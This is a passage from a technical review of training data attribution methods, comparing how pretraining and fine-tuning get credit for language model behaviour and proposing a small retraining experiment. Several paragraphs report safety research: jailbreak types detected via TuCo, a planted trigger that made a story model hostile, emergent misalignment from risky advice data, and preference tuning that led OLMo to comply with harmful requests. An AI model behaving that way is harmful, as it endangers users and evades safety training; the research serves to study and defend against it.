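The page that teaches the fact has the largest effect on the assistant's answer but almost no base-relative score. The phrasing page scores strongly negative, even though it made the answer slightly more likely, because it left less for fine-tuning to change. A page scores positive only if its effect grows during fine-tuning, which could be true of the code that prepared a model to learn arithmetic in the experiment described earlier. Pretraining can therefore get some credit, but wherever fine-tuning preserves what pretraining did, the function credits fine-tuning by construction.

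Log-probabilities complicate the comparison because of the factor of $1-p$ that Yu and colleagues removed by using log-odds. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95, and a web page raises the log-odds by 0.2 in both models. The page then raises the log-probability by about 0.1 in the base model but only 0.01 in the fine-tuned one, so its base-relative score is −0.09. With log-odds as the output, the score would be zero, because fine-tuning didn't change the page's effect on the log-odds.

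The mixed design already treats $T$ as the identity, so approximating these scores for pretraining documents would only require subtracting the base model's query gradient from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting scores would still contain the design's errors about retention, including in the phrasing page's score.

### Where the difference hides the source

The base-relative function suits a developer who will keep the base model and wants to know which fine-tuning data changed its behaviour, or an auditor investigating a fault that appeared only after fine-tuning. It doesn't reliably show where a capability came from. For example, the base model presumably already encoded the height of Everest, so most of the difference in the answer's log-probability would come from the phrasing. Crediting fine-tuning with that difference wouldn't show where the model learned the height.

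*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem. The researchers fine-tuned a midtrained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 instruction examples and chose seven behaviours that differed between the developers' fine-tuned model and the midtrained one, such as using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. The last behaviour should have been easy to remove, since less than 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern". But removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of examples didn't make the model say it less often. Deleting the bold markers from every training example didn't reduce bold text either.

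Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours, which suggests that they were already part of an assistant persona in the midtrained model. In another test, the researchers gave both models a fine-tuned response cut off just before the behaviour appeared. The midtrained model usually went on to show the behaviour too, with refusal and validating feelings the main exceptions. Refusal was also the one behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. The experiments don't rule out the other explanation, that fine-tuning taught the behaviours through weak signals spread over all its data. If the persona explanation is right, a base-relative score would credit fine-tuning for behaviours it had mostly drawn out of the model.

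Similarly, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that a model's answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after instruction tuning, the first alignment stage it tested. It suggests that the convergence may have begun earlier.

The two effects of pretraining can also fail to cancel. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, some of which were much less misaligned than others before further fine-tuning. After narrow fine-tuning on harmful data, all four became misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently better. Suppose some documents had lowered the log-probability of a harmful answer by 2 before this fine-tuning but had no effect on it afterwards. With the earlier model as the base, their combined base-relative score for that answer would be 0 − (−2) = +2. The score would be positive because the documents widened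 the gap that fine-tuning closed, even though they did not make the final model more harmful.

### Selecting and weighting by the difference

Base-relative values do change the scores if researchers use them to decide which tokens or responses to explain. Let $r_t$ be the base-relative log-probability of token $t$, and use it as a fixed weight. The query gradient becomes

$$\sum_t r_t\, \nabla h_t(\theta_F),$$

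where $h_t$ is the log-probability of that token. Suppose fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the digits in the Everest answer by 0.1 and that of the words around them by 2.5. The surrounding words then get 25 times the weight of the digits, so examples that taught phrasing move up the ranking, even though the score still uses only one checkpoint.

The weight given to each token can greatly affect which training documents are found. Yu and colleagues made two changes to how tokens in those documents are scored. In one test, each change alone raised the share of correct documents found from 1 per cent to about a third, and the two together raised it to 100 per cent.

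Whole queries can be selected the same way. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on a set of reasoning examples and compared its answers on a maths benchmark before and after. It kept the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and scored the training examples by their influence on the loss for these answers. The base model's answers helped determine which questions were kept, but the study didn't subtract the base model's log-probabilities from the output.

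### Debias and Denoise Attribution

Another approach subtracts the base model's influence scores instead of its output. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, call their method Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA). They argue that fitting errors, including biases already present in the starting model, distort influence scores. Their correction is

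$$-\nabla f(\theta_F)^\top\big[\nabla L(z,\theta_F) - \beta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_B)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a tuned coefficient and $\theta_B$ stands for the model before fine-tuning. The formula leaves out curvature.

The final version of the method averages the ordinary gradient product over checkpoints from each pass through the data, which is the "denoise" part. It then subtracts the product computed entirely at the starting model, without a coefficient, and takes the difference between the scores for correct and hallucinated outputs.

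Subtracting the base model's output would not produce DDA's correction. DDA scores fine-tuning examples, and the base model doesn't depend on them, so the subtraction would leave their scores unchanged. Wu and colleagues instead put the subtracted term into an "effective" gradient, without deriving it from the training steps. TracIn would add an early checkpoint's gradient product rather than subtract it, since the step taken there also contributed to what the model learned.

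In the earlier one-parameter model, the fine-tuning example with a target of 1 had a true effect of +0.149 and an ordinary score of +0.050. With $\beta = 1$, DDA's correction changes that score to −0.95. Every other example also scores −0.95, because moving the parameter changes all their gradients by the same amount. Any success DDA has in a real model must therefore depend on differences that this simple model lacks.

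DDA did succeed on its benchmark. Wu and colleagues took about 204,000 news articles with summaries and replaced some place names in the summaries, for example changing England to China in about half the summaries that mentioned England. This changed about 2 per cent of the data. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters, collected summaries with the wrong place name, and tried to find the altered training examples.

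DDA's AUC averaged 0.916 for Llama 2 and 0.896 across all three models, compared with 0.744 for a keyword search. None of the other gradient methods exceeded 0.72 on any replacement. Removing parts of DDA for Llama 2 and the change from England to China gave these results:

| Version | Correct examples among the top 500 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.0% | 0.935 |
| One checkpoint instead of the average | 45.8% | 0.848 |
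| No subtraction of the starting model's score | 15.8% | 0.679 |

In a separate test with $\beta$ from 0 to 1.5, the AUC levelled off at low values, while getting accurate top results required higher ones. Subtraction mattered most. A plausible reason is that an article about English cricket resembles a query about English cricket at both checkpoints, so subtracting the earlier score removes some of this similarity and leaves more of the altered name's effect.

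This doesn't show that DDA corrects the division of credit between pretraining and fine-tuning. Its "base" models were already chat models, it scored no pretraining documents, and finding altered examples isn't the same as predicting the effect of removing them. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, warns that earlier fact-tracing tests strongly favour matches in wording. DDA beat the keyword search, so it did more than match words, but the keyword search beat every other gradient method in the test.

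Later findings cast doubt on treating the starting model's influence as bias. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores for fine-tuning data with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The pre-fine-tuning scores predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour slightly better than the post-fine-tuning scores, which had a linear datamodeling score of 0.161. Subtracting the earlier scores could therefore remove useful information. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* avoids comparing influence scores across checkpoints because each score depends on the shape of the loss around its own checkpoint. Neither study tested DDA, and it isn't among the ten methods Yu and colleagues compared.

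### Splitting the computation with TuCo

Another way to measure what fine-tuning contributed is to look inside the model while it processes a prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the hidden state. At layer $l$, they give the fine-tuned model's hidden state $x_l$ to the corresponding layer of the base model. Its output is the pretraining component, $\mathrm{PT}_l$. The fine-tuned layer's output minus this is the fine-tuning component, $\mathrm{FT}_l$. The next hidden state is exactly

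$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{PT}_l + \mathrm{FT}_l.$$

The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, adds up each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_l \mathrm{FT}_l\big\|}{\big\|\sum_l \mathrm{PT}_l\big\| + \big\|\sum_l \mathrm{FT}_l\big\|}.$$

If the summed pretraining component has size 80 and the summed fine-tuning component has size 20, TuCo is 0.2. Nuti and colleagues also prove that if the accumulated fine-tuning component stays small relative to the pretraining component at every layer, the final hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models can't be far apart.

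To check that the component matters, they scaled it by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the model ran. Increasing it by 25 per cent raised one Llama 2 model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. Choosing the best factor for each MMLU task significantly improved performance on 71 per cent of the tasks, with average gains of about 1 to 3 per cent.

TuCo was generally lower for web text than for chats, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth. Three kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, also lowered TuCo: optimised strings of characters, translation into languages with little training data, and long lists of harmful examples. TuCo was lower when these attacks succeeded than when they failed, and it separated the two outcomes with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.94 in four of six models. The other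 two AUCs were 0.66 for a Vicuna model and 0.51 for a Llama 3 model on which attacks almost never succeeded.

Comparing only the final hidden states can miss some of this activity. As Nuti and colleagues added refusal examples before a harmless question, the difference between the two models' final states at first shrank, while TuCo rose. A base-relative log-probability also measures only the end of the computation, so it could miss the same activity.

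But TuCo's split doesn't divide causal credit, because from the second layer on, the pretraining component responds to hidden states that fine-tuning has already changed. If a small change in an early layer switched on a large computation learned in pretraining, TuCo could be low even though the response depended on fine-tuning. TuCo also doesn't score training data, so it can't identify the examples responsible. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) also works with whole stages, but it estimates how the model's behaviour would have differed if a stage's training had been changed.

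### Contrasting two responses

A contrastive output function compares two responses under the same model, for example

$$c(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}) - \log p_\theta(\text{harmless answer}).$$

Both terms depend on the same parameters, so subtracting the second does change the gradient. What the two answers share tends to cancel, as in the harmful-advice study by Paulo and colleagues. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) similarly subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic queries when scoring documents for toxic text, because documents can otherwise score high through punctuation and common words. Unlike a base-relative function, a contrastive one doesn't favour either stage by construction. A web page that made the harmful answer more likely than the harmless one gets credit even if fine-tuning fully preserved its effect.

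Researchers can also compare two checkpoints by passing the responses of both through a single model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this for OLMo 2 after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. The tuned model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The study passed the responses from before and after tuning through the earlier checkpoint and took the difference between their average activations, the numbers the network computes internally. It then looked for preference pairs whose accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction.

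Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of about 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference tuning reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent. The method did better overall than an adaptation of LESS, though not when removing the smallest number of pairs, and took about 12 GPU-hours compared with 128 for the adaptation. The question here was what one stage had changed, and retraining confirmed that the data from that stage mattered. The method didn't search earlier data for the knowledge that made compliance possible.

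Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used similar differences in activations to predict how preference tuning would change Olmo 3's values. Their predictions, which required no training, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

### Concept directions

A single response may be a poor example of the behaviour in question. Kowal and colleagues instead use a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $a(x,\theta)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, the output function is $v^\top a(x,\theta)$, and the score, which they call Concept Influence, is up to sign

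$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x,\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

Measuring outputs relative to the base model changes what the query gradient measures but does not change the rest of the influence function. An influence score computed this way at the fine-tuned checkpoint would have the same problems with pretraining documents as any other single-checkpoint score.

Kowal and colleagues simplify the score by replacing the curvature with the identity and ignoring how the activations depend on the parameters. The result approximates a method called projection difference:

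$$v^\top\big[a(\text{training response}) - a(\text{model's own response})\big].$$

The model's own response comes from before fine-tuning, so this score is relative to the base model. A training answer full of flattery teaches little flattery to a model that would have flattered the user anyway. The vector filter, an even simpler method, leaves out the model's own response, so it can't tell whether the model would already have flattered the user.

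Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that mixed equal amounts of harmless and misaligned data, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned again. Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than standard influence functions did on every dataset. For sycophancy, projection difference produced the largest reduction on two of the four. They suggest this is because the base model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own response helped find the examples that would increase the trait.

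| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Standard influence function | 1,161 |

The faster methods were less reliable when the training data differed greatly from the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on maths problems with wrong answers. On an ordinary set of assistant conversations, however, it worked best. Training on the 5 per cent of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them (67) and a lower "evil" score (0.8 instead of 2.3). The base model scored 38 for instruction following and 0.5 for "evil".

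The concept can also come from a comparison with the base model. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to give hostile outputs after a trigger phrase. They compared features learned from the models before and after this training, on both clean and triggered data, and kept those that seemed to arise only from the fine-tuning. Using these features as concepts, Concept Influence identified the examples that caused the hostile behaviour without being given the trigger phrase, and its average precision reached up to 0.946.

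## What retraining and other tests show about credit between stages

Using a different output function changes what influence scores explain, but not whether they divide credit correctly between pretraining and fine-tuning. Checking that division requires retraining the model on different data, because the scores are meant to predict how the resulting model would differ.

### What a cross-stage test must measure

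A test has to remove data from both stages, retrain, and compare the actual changes in the output with the predicted ones. When it removes pretraining documents, it must also repeat the fine-tuning. Otherwise it can't detect errors in the predictions of how much of a document's effect survives fine-tuning.

Suppose the scores predict that removing a set of pretraining documents will change the output by $P_1$, and retraining actually changes it by $A_1$. Let $P_2$ and $A_2$ be the same quantities for fine-tuning examples. After removing many different sets, one can fit a slope for each stage:

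$$A_1 \approx a_1 P_1, \qquad A_2 \approx a_2 P_2.$$

If the scores are right, both slopes are 1. If both slopes are 2, every score is half the size it should be, but each stage still gets the right share of credit. The shares are wrong when the slopes differ. In the earlier example, a method reported true effects of 80 and 20 units as 8 and 20, so its slopes would be 10 and 1.

Rankings within a stage can't reveal errors in how credit is split between stages, because multiplying every pretraining score by the same positive number changes $a_1$ but not the order of the documents.

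The slopes are only meaningful if the effects of the two stages roughly add up, which fails when both stages teach the same thing. These invented figures show how likely a model is to give the right height for a mountain:

| Pretraining documents about it | Fine-tuning examples about it | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.8 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.7 |
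| Removed | Removed | 0.1 |

Removing only the pretraining documents lowers the probability by 0.2, and removing only the fine-tuning examples lowers it by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.8, so most of the credit is shared. One convention for dividing the credit, the Shapley value, averages each stage's effect over the two possible orders of removal. This gives pretraining 0.45 and fine-tuning 0.35, and calculating it requires all four models.

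None of the tests described so far can provide both slopes. Bae and colleagues removed only first-stage data in their two-stage experiment, and Ruis and colleagues removed only fine-tuning data. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes Matlin and colleagues' unlearning test as causal, but that test didn't repeat the fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues' reference measure, further training, repeats neither stage.

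### Crossing two base models with two instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning to find out where language models get cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases in every model, scoring each bias from −1 to 1.

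To see which stage mattered more, they grouped the models by base model or by instruction dataset and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score is close to 1 when models resemble their own group much more than the other, and near 0 when the grouping explains little.

| Grouping | One score per bias | 200 scenario scores per bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
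| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data did. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned. But all these scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models sharply.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but their results for individual biases suggest a more complicated answer. Belief bias, for example, is the effect of a conclusion's believability on whether the model accepts a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much of it. The developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50 respectively. After the swap, most models kept the sign associated with their base model. Fine-tuning was therefore needed for the bias to appear, while the base model largely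 determined its direction. The question of how much of the bias came from each stage has no simple answer, for the same reason as in the mountain example.

The comparison also depends on how different the alternatives are. Two similar instruction datasets would make fine-tuning look unimportant even if skipping it would change the model completely. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the result credits the base model as a whole, not specifically its documents. Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned through adapters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change. They didn't compute influence scores. Their results give reason to doubt any method that assigns fine-tuning examples nearly all the credit for such biases, but can't show which method divides credit correctly.

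### When removing fine-tuning data changes little

Rosser and Lee tested the fine-tuning side in the Olmo 3 filtering experiments discussed earlier. They ranked instruction examples using methods including EK-FAC, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations), and a language model that read and rated each example. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent mostly worked no better than random removal, and removing the top 25 per cent didn't significantly beat random removal for most behaviours either.

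Refusal was the exception. Training only on coding problems didn't increase it, but it reappeared when the training set also included the quarter of the data that the probe or the language model had ranked highest for refusal. So at least one behaviour could be traced to particular fine-tuning examples.

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The mixture produced emergent misalignment, which was known to come from the financial advice. They then removed half of the mixture.

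| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of removed examples that were harmful | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the harmful examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. It barely beat random removal, although it had slightly outperformed a harmfulness classifier in the career-advice study by Paulo and colleagues. Its failure on the broad behaviours may therefore partly reflect weak scores. That explanation is less plausible for the probe and the language model, which worked well here but still failed on most of the broad behaviours.

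Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that fine-tuning mostly drew out an existing assistant persona. This is plausible for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data included Tulu 3, which its developers later used to build some of the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated two of the removal experiments on a model that hadn't been through midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid, and training only on coding problems reproduced less of the full fine-tuning's effect. Both results fit the idea that midtraining deserves some of the credit, but this model needed four times as much fine-tuning to behave like an assistant, so midtraining wasn't the only difference.

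In a quick replication, one reader found that deleting bold markers did reduce bold text if the right data was changed. The same reader found bold text in 69 per cent of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29 per cent in the original experiment, so much less of the bolding would be due to fine-tuning. Another objection was that the title was too broad, and the reply conceded that the work doesn't apply to filtering pretraining data. The fine-tuned model was also a weak assistant. By one test, only 49 per cent of its answers were usable, compared with 98 per cent for the developers' own model.

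Even if a behaviour clearly persists after the fine-tuning data suspected of causing it is removed, that doesn't show that pretraining caused it. Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated this with a Gemini 3 Flash base model and 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when they trained it on a stronger Gemini model's responses to these prompts, but not when they used the original Olmo responses. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date removed the confusion, but dropping those prompts altogether had almost no effect.

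The remaining Gemini responses were apparently enough to teach the confusion, unless the Olmo responses taught the opposite. A removal test would have given the date prompts almost no credit, even though the cause lay entirely in the fine-tuning responses. Detecting such redundant causes requires removing or replacing large sets of data, as well as making the small changes that influence scores describe.

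### Rewriting examples and comparing checkpoints

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also compared removing training examples with replacing them. It fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples and studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. It used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on this behaviour, then took 1,600 examples from either end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses.

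Deleting examples chosen by influence score, or doubling their weight, didn't reliably beat making the same changes to random examples, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting examples as refusals worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model originally declined 47 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised that to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the top-ranked examples and 63 per cent for the bottom-ranked ones.

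Rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it, so the effect of the rewrite doesn't measure what the model learned from the original. The ranking was a good guide to where to intervene, which is useful to a developer but isn't evidence about credit. If the scores can't predict the effect of deleting fine-tuning examples, the slope $a_2$ is unreliable even before fine-tuning is compared with pretraining.

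The study argues against comparing influence scores across checkpoints because the query gradient, the curvature and the example's gradient all change, so a difference between two scores can't be attributed to the example alone. To compare an original response with its rewritten version, the study therefore kept the checkpoint, query gradient and curvature fixed and changed only the example's gradient.

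This is a good objection to scoring web documents entirely at the base model and instruction examples entirely at the fine-tuned model, then merging the two lists. The first set of scores describes the base model's output and the second describes the assistant's. But it doesn't follow that every score must come from one checkpoint. SOURCE takes gradients from both stages and uses the retention factor to convert them into effects on the same final output. These effects are in the same units, but their accuracy has to be tested.

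The query-free measure in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* also puts scores from different checkpoints on a common scale, but it can't explain a particular answer.

### A known source in the pretraining data

To test pretraining scores, researchers need to know which documents taught the model something. *Under the Influence* trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a chosen property. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as reflexives ("the boy hurt himself"), and a set of facts. The study kept only the test questions that the models got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them, so the removed sentences were known to matter.

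It then ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the right answer and on a wrong one, and checked how many of the top ten had the property. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top sentences had it, compared with at most 30 per cent for reflexives. A keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent with a broad collection of texts and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

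Some apparent errors may reflect real influence. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, while 19 per cent mentioned both. Sentences about Paris alone could still make "Paris" a more likely answer. The study removed whole groups of sentences, so it can't show whether any single one mattered. Facts were also hard to isolate, since removing their supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

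These results show that influence functions can find relevant pretraining data, at least in small models trained once with one seed. They don't show how large the effects are, because the study scaled all gradients to unit length. The study also had no fine-tuning stage, but adding one would be easy because the models are public. To measure retention directly, without influence scores, researchers could fine-tune the full and filtered versions on the same instruction data and check how much of the difference between them remains.

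### Gradient size as a rival explanation

A score can also appear to find the right data for the wrong reason. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* with BehaviorTrace, a toolkit for checking attribution in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for some of its own responses. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to say "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the invented word "frobnitz". The model first learned the association from ten supervised examples. Then, early in 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of its responses could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

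The attribution methods had to find the responses that earned the bonus. The table shows their precision with three random seeds.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient similarity does well, but only about as well as gradient size alone, which contains no information about the behaviour. With this training method, the model learns only when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the steps where the model learned anything at all. Within those steps, no method did clearly better than chance, though this was partly because all the responses in a step shared one gradient.

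The same confusion could distort a comparison between stages. If pretraining documents have larger gradients than well-fitted instruction examples, a score that mostly reflects gradient size will rank the pretraining documents higher for almost any query. A test should include a ranking by gradient size alone and check that the real scores do better.

Nautiyal also retrained models in an earlier, closely matched setup. Removing the responses that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 with the three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses changed nothing. With the first seed, the rate was still about 0.65 after the removal, presumably because of the ten supervised examples. This experiment comes close to measuring the contributions of two stages, but Nautiyal didn't remove or score the supervised examples, and the experiment didn't cover pretraining.

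Chance differences between runs were also large. In the main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with rates of 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70. With only one run per condition, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the data.

### An affordable experiment

A small model would be enough to test directly how credit should be divided between pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1.3 billion tokens would take about an hour on one H100 GPU, assuming a quarter of its peak speed. Fine-tuning the model on 20 million tokens of short questions and answers would take a minute or two.

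The planted behaviours should include both facts and a habit, since fine-tuning probably preserves the two differently. For the facts, researchers could invent 400 mountains and divide them into four groups, with heights stated only in pretraining documents, only in fine-tuning examples, in both or in neither. For the habit, they could train the model to put a set phrase before its answers. The phrase would appear only in pretraining for questions about rivers, only in fine-tuning for questions about lakes, in both for deserts and in neither for islands. A pilot run should confirm that the model learns the facts and the habit.

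The grid would have five settings for each stage:

1. Keep everything.
2. Remove 10 per cent of the planted texts.
3. Remove half of them.
4. Remove all of them.
5. Remove equally many unrelated texts, as a control.

Ordinary text would replace whatever is removed, so every run has the same number of steps. With five seeds, this takes 25 pretraining runs. Fine-tuning each base model in all five ways gives 125 final models, for roughly 30 GPU-hours in total. Computing the scores would add to this, but the whole experiment should still take less than the 730 GPU-hours needed to reproduce *Under the Influence*.

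Researchers would compute the scores on the models trained with all the data, then compare these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint for gradients | Base, fine-tuned, mixed, averaged within each stage |
| Data for curvature | None, pretraining, fine-tuning, an equal mix, each stage's own |
| Retention | Ignored, or estimated with SOURCE |
| Parameters | All, or only an adapter in a parallel set of fine-tuning runs |
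| Output function | Log-probability, log-odds, base-relative log-probability |
| Normalisation | None, cosine |
| Controls | Gradient size alone, keyword search, random scores |

The mixed design was made only for pretraining documents, so it would need gradients from the fine-tuned model for the instruction examples. For each combination, the small removals would give the slopes $a_1$ and $a_2$, separately for facts and habits. The larger removals would show how much of the credit is shared. Cosine scores have no natural scale, so only the ratio of their slopes would be informative.

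If scores from the fine-tuned checkpoint alone gave equal slopes for both behaviours, the objections to those scores would matter less in practice than in theory. If the mixed design were accurate for facts but greatly overstated the effect of pretraining documents on habits, retention would be the likely cause, and SOURCE should do better. If SOURCE also failed, the next causes to check would be its fixed averages and approximate curvature.

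A result from such a small model might not hold for one with billions of parameters. Planted texts are also easier to trace than the broad behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied, which don't seem to depend on any small set of examples. A second version of the experiment could put a weak trace of the habit in every answer in the instruction dataset.
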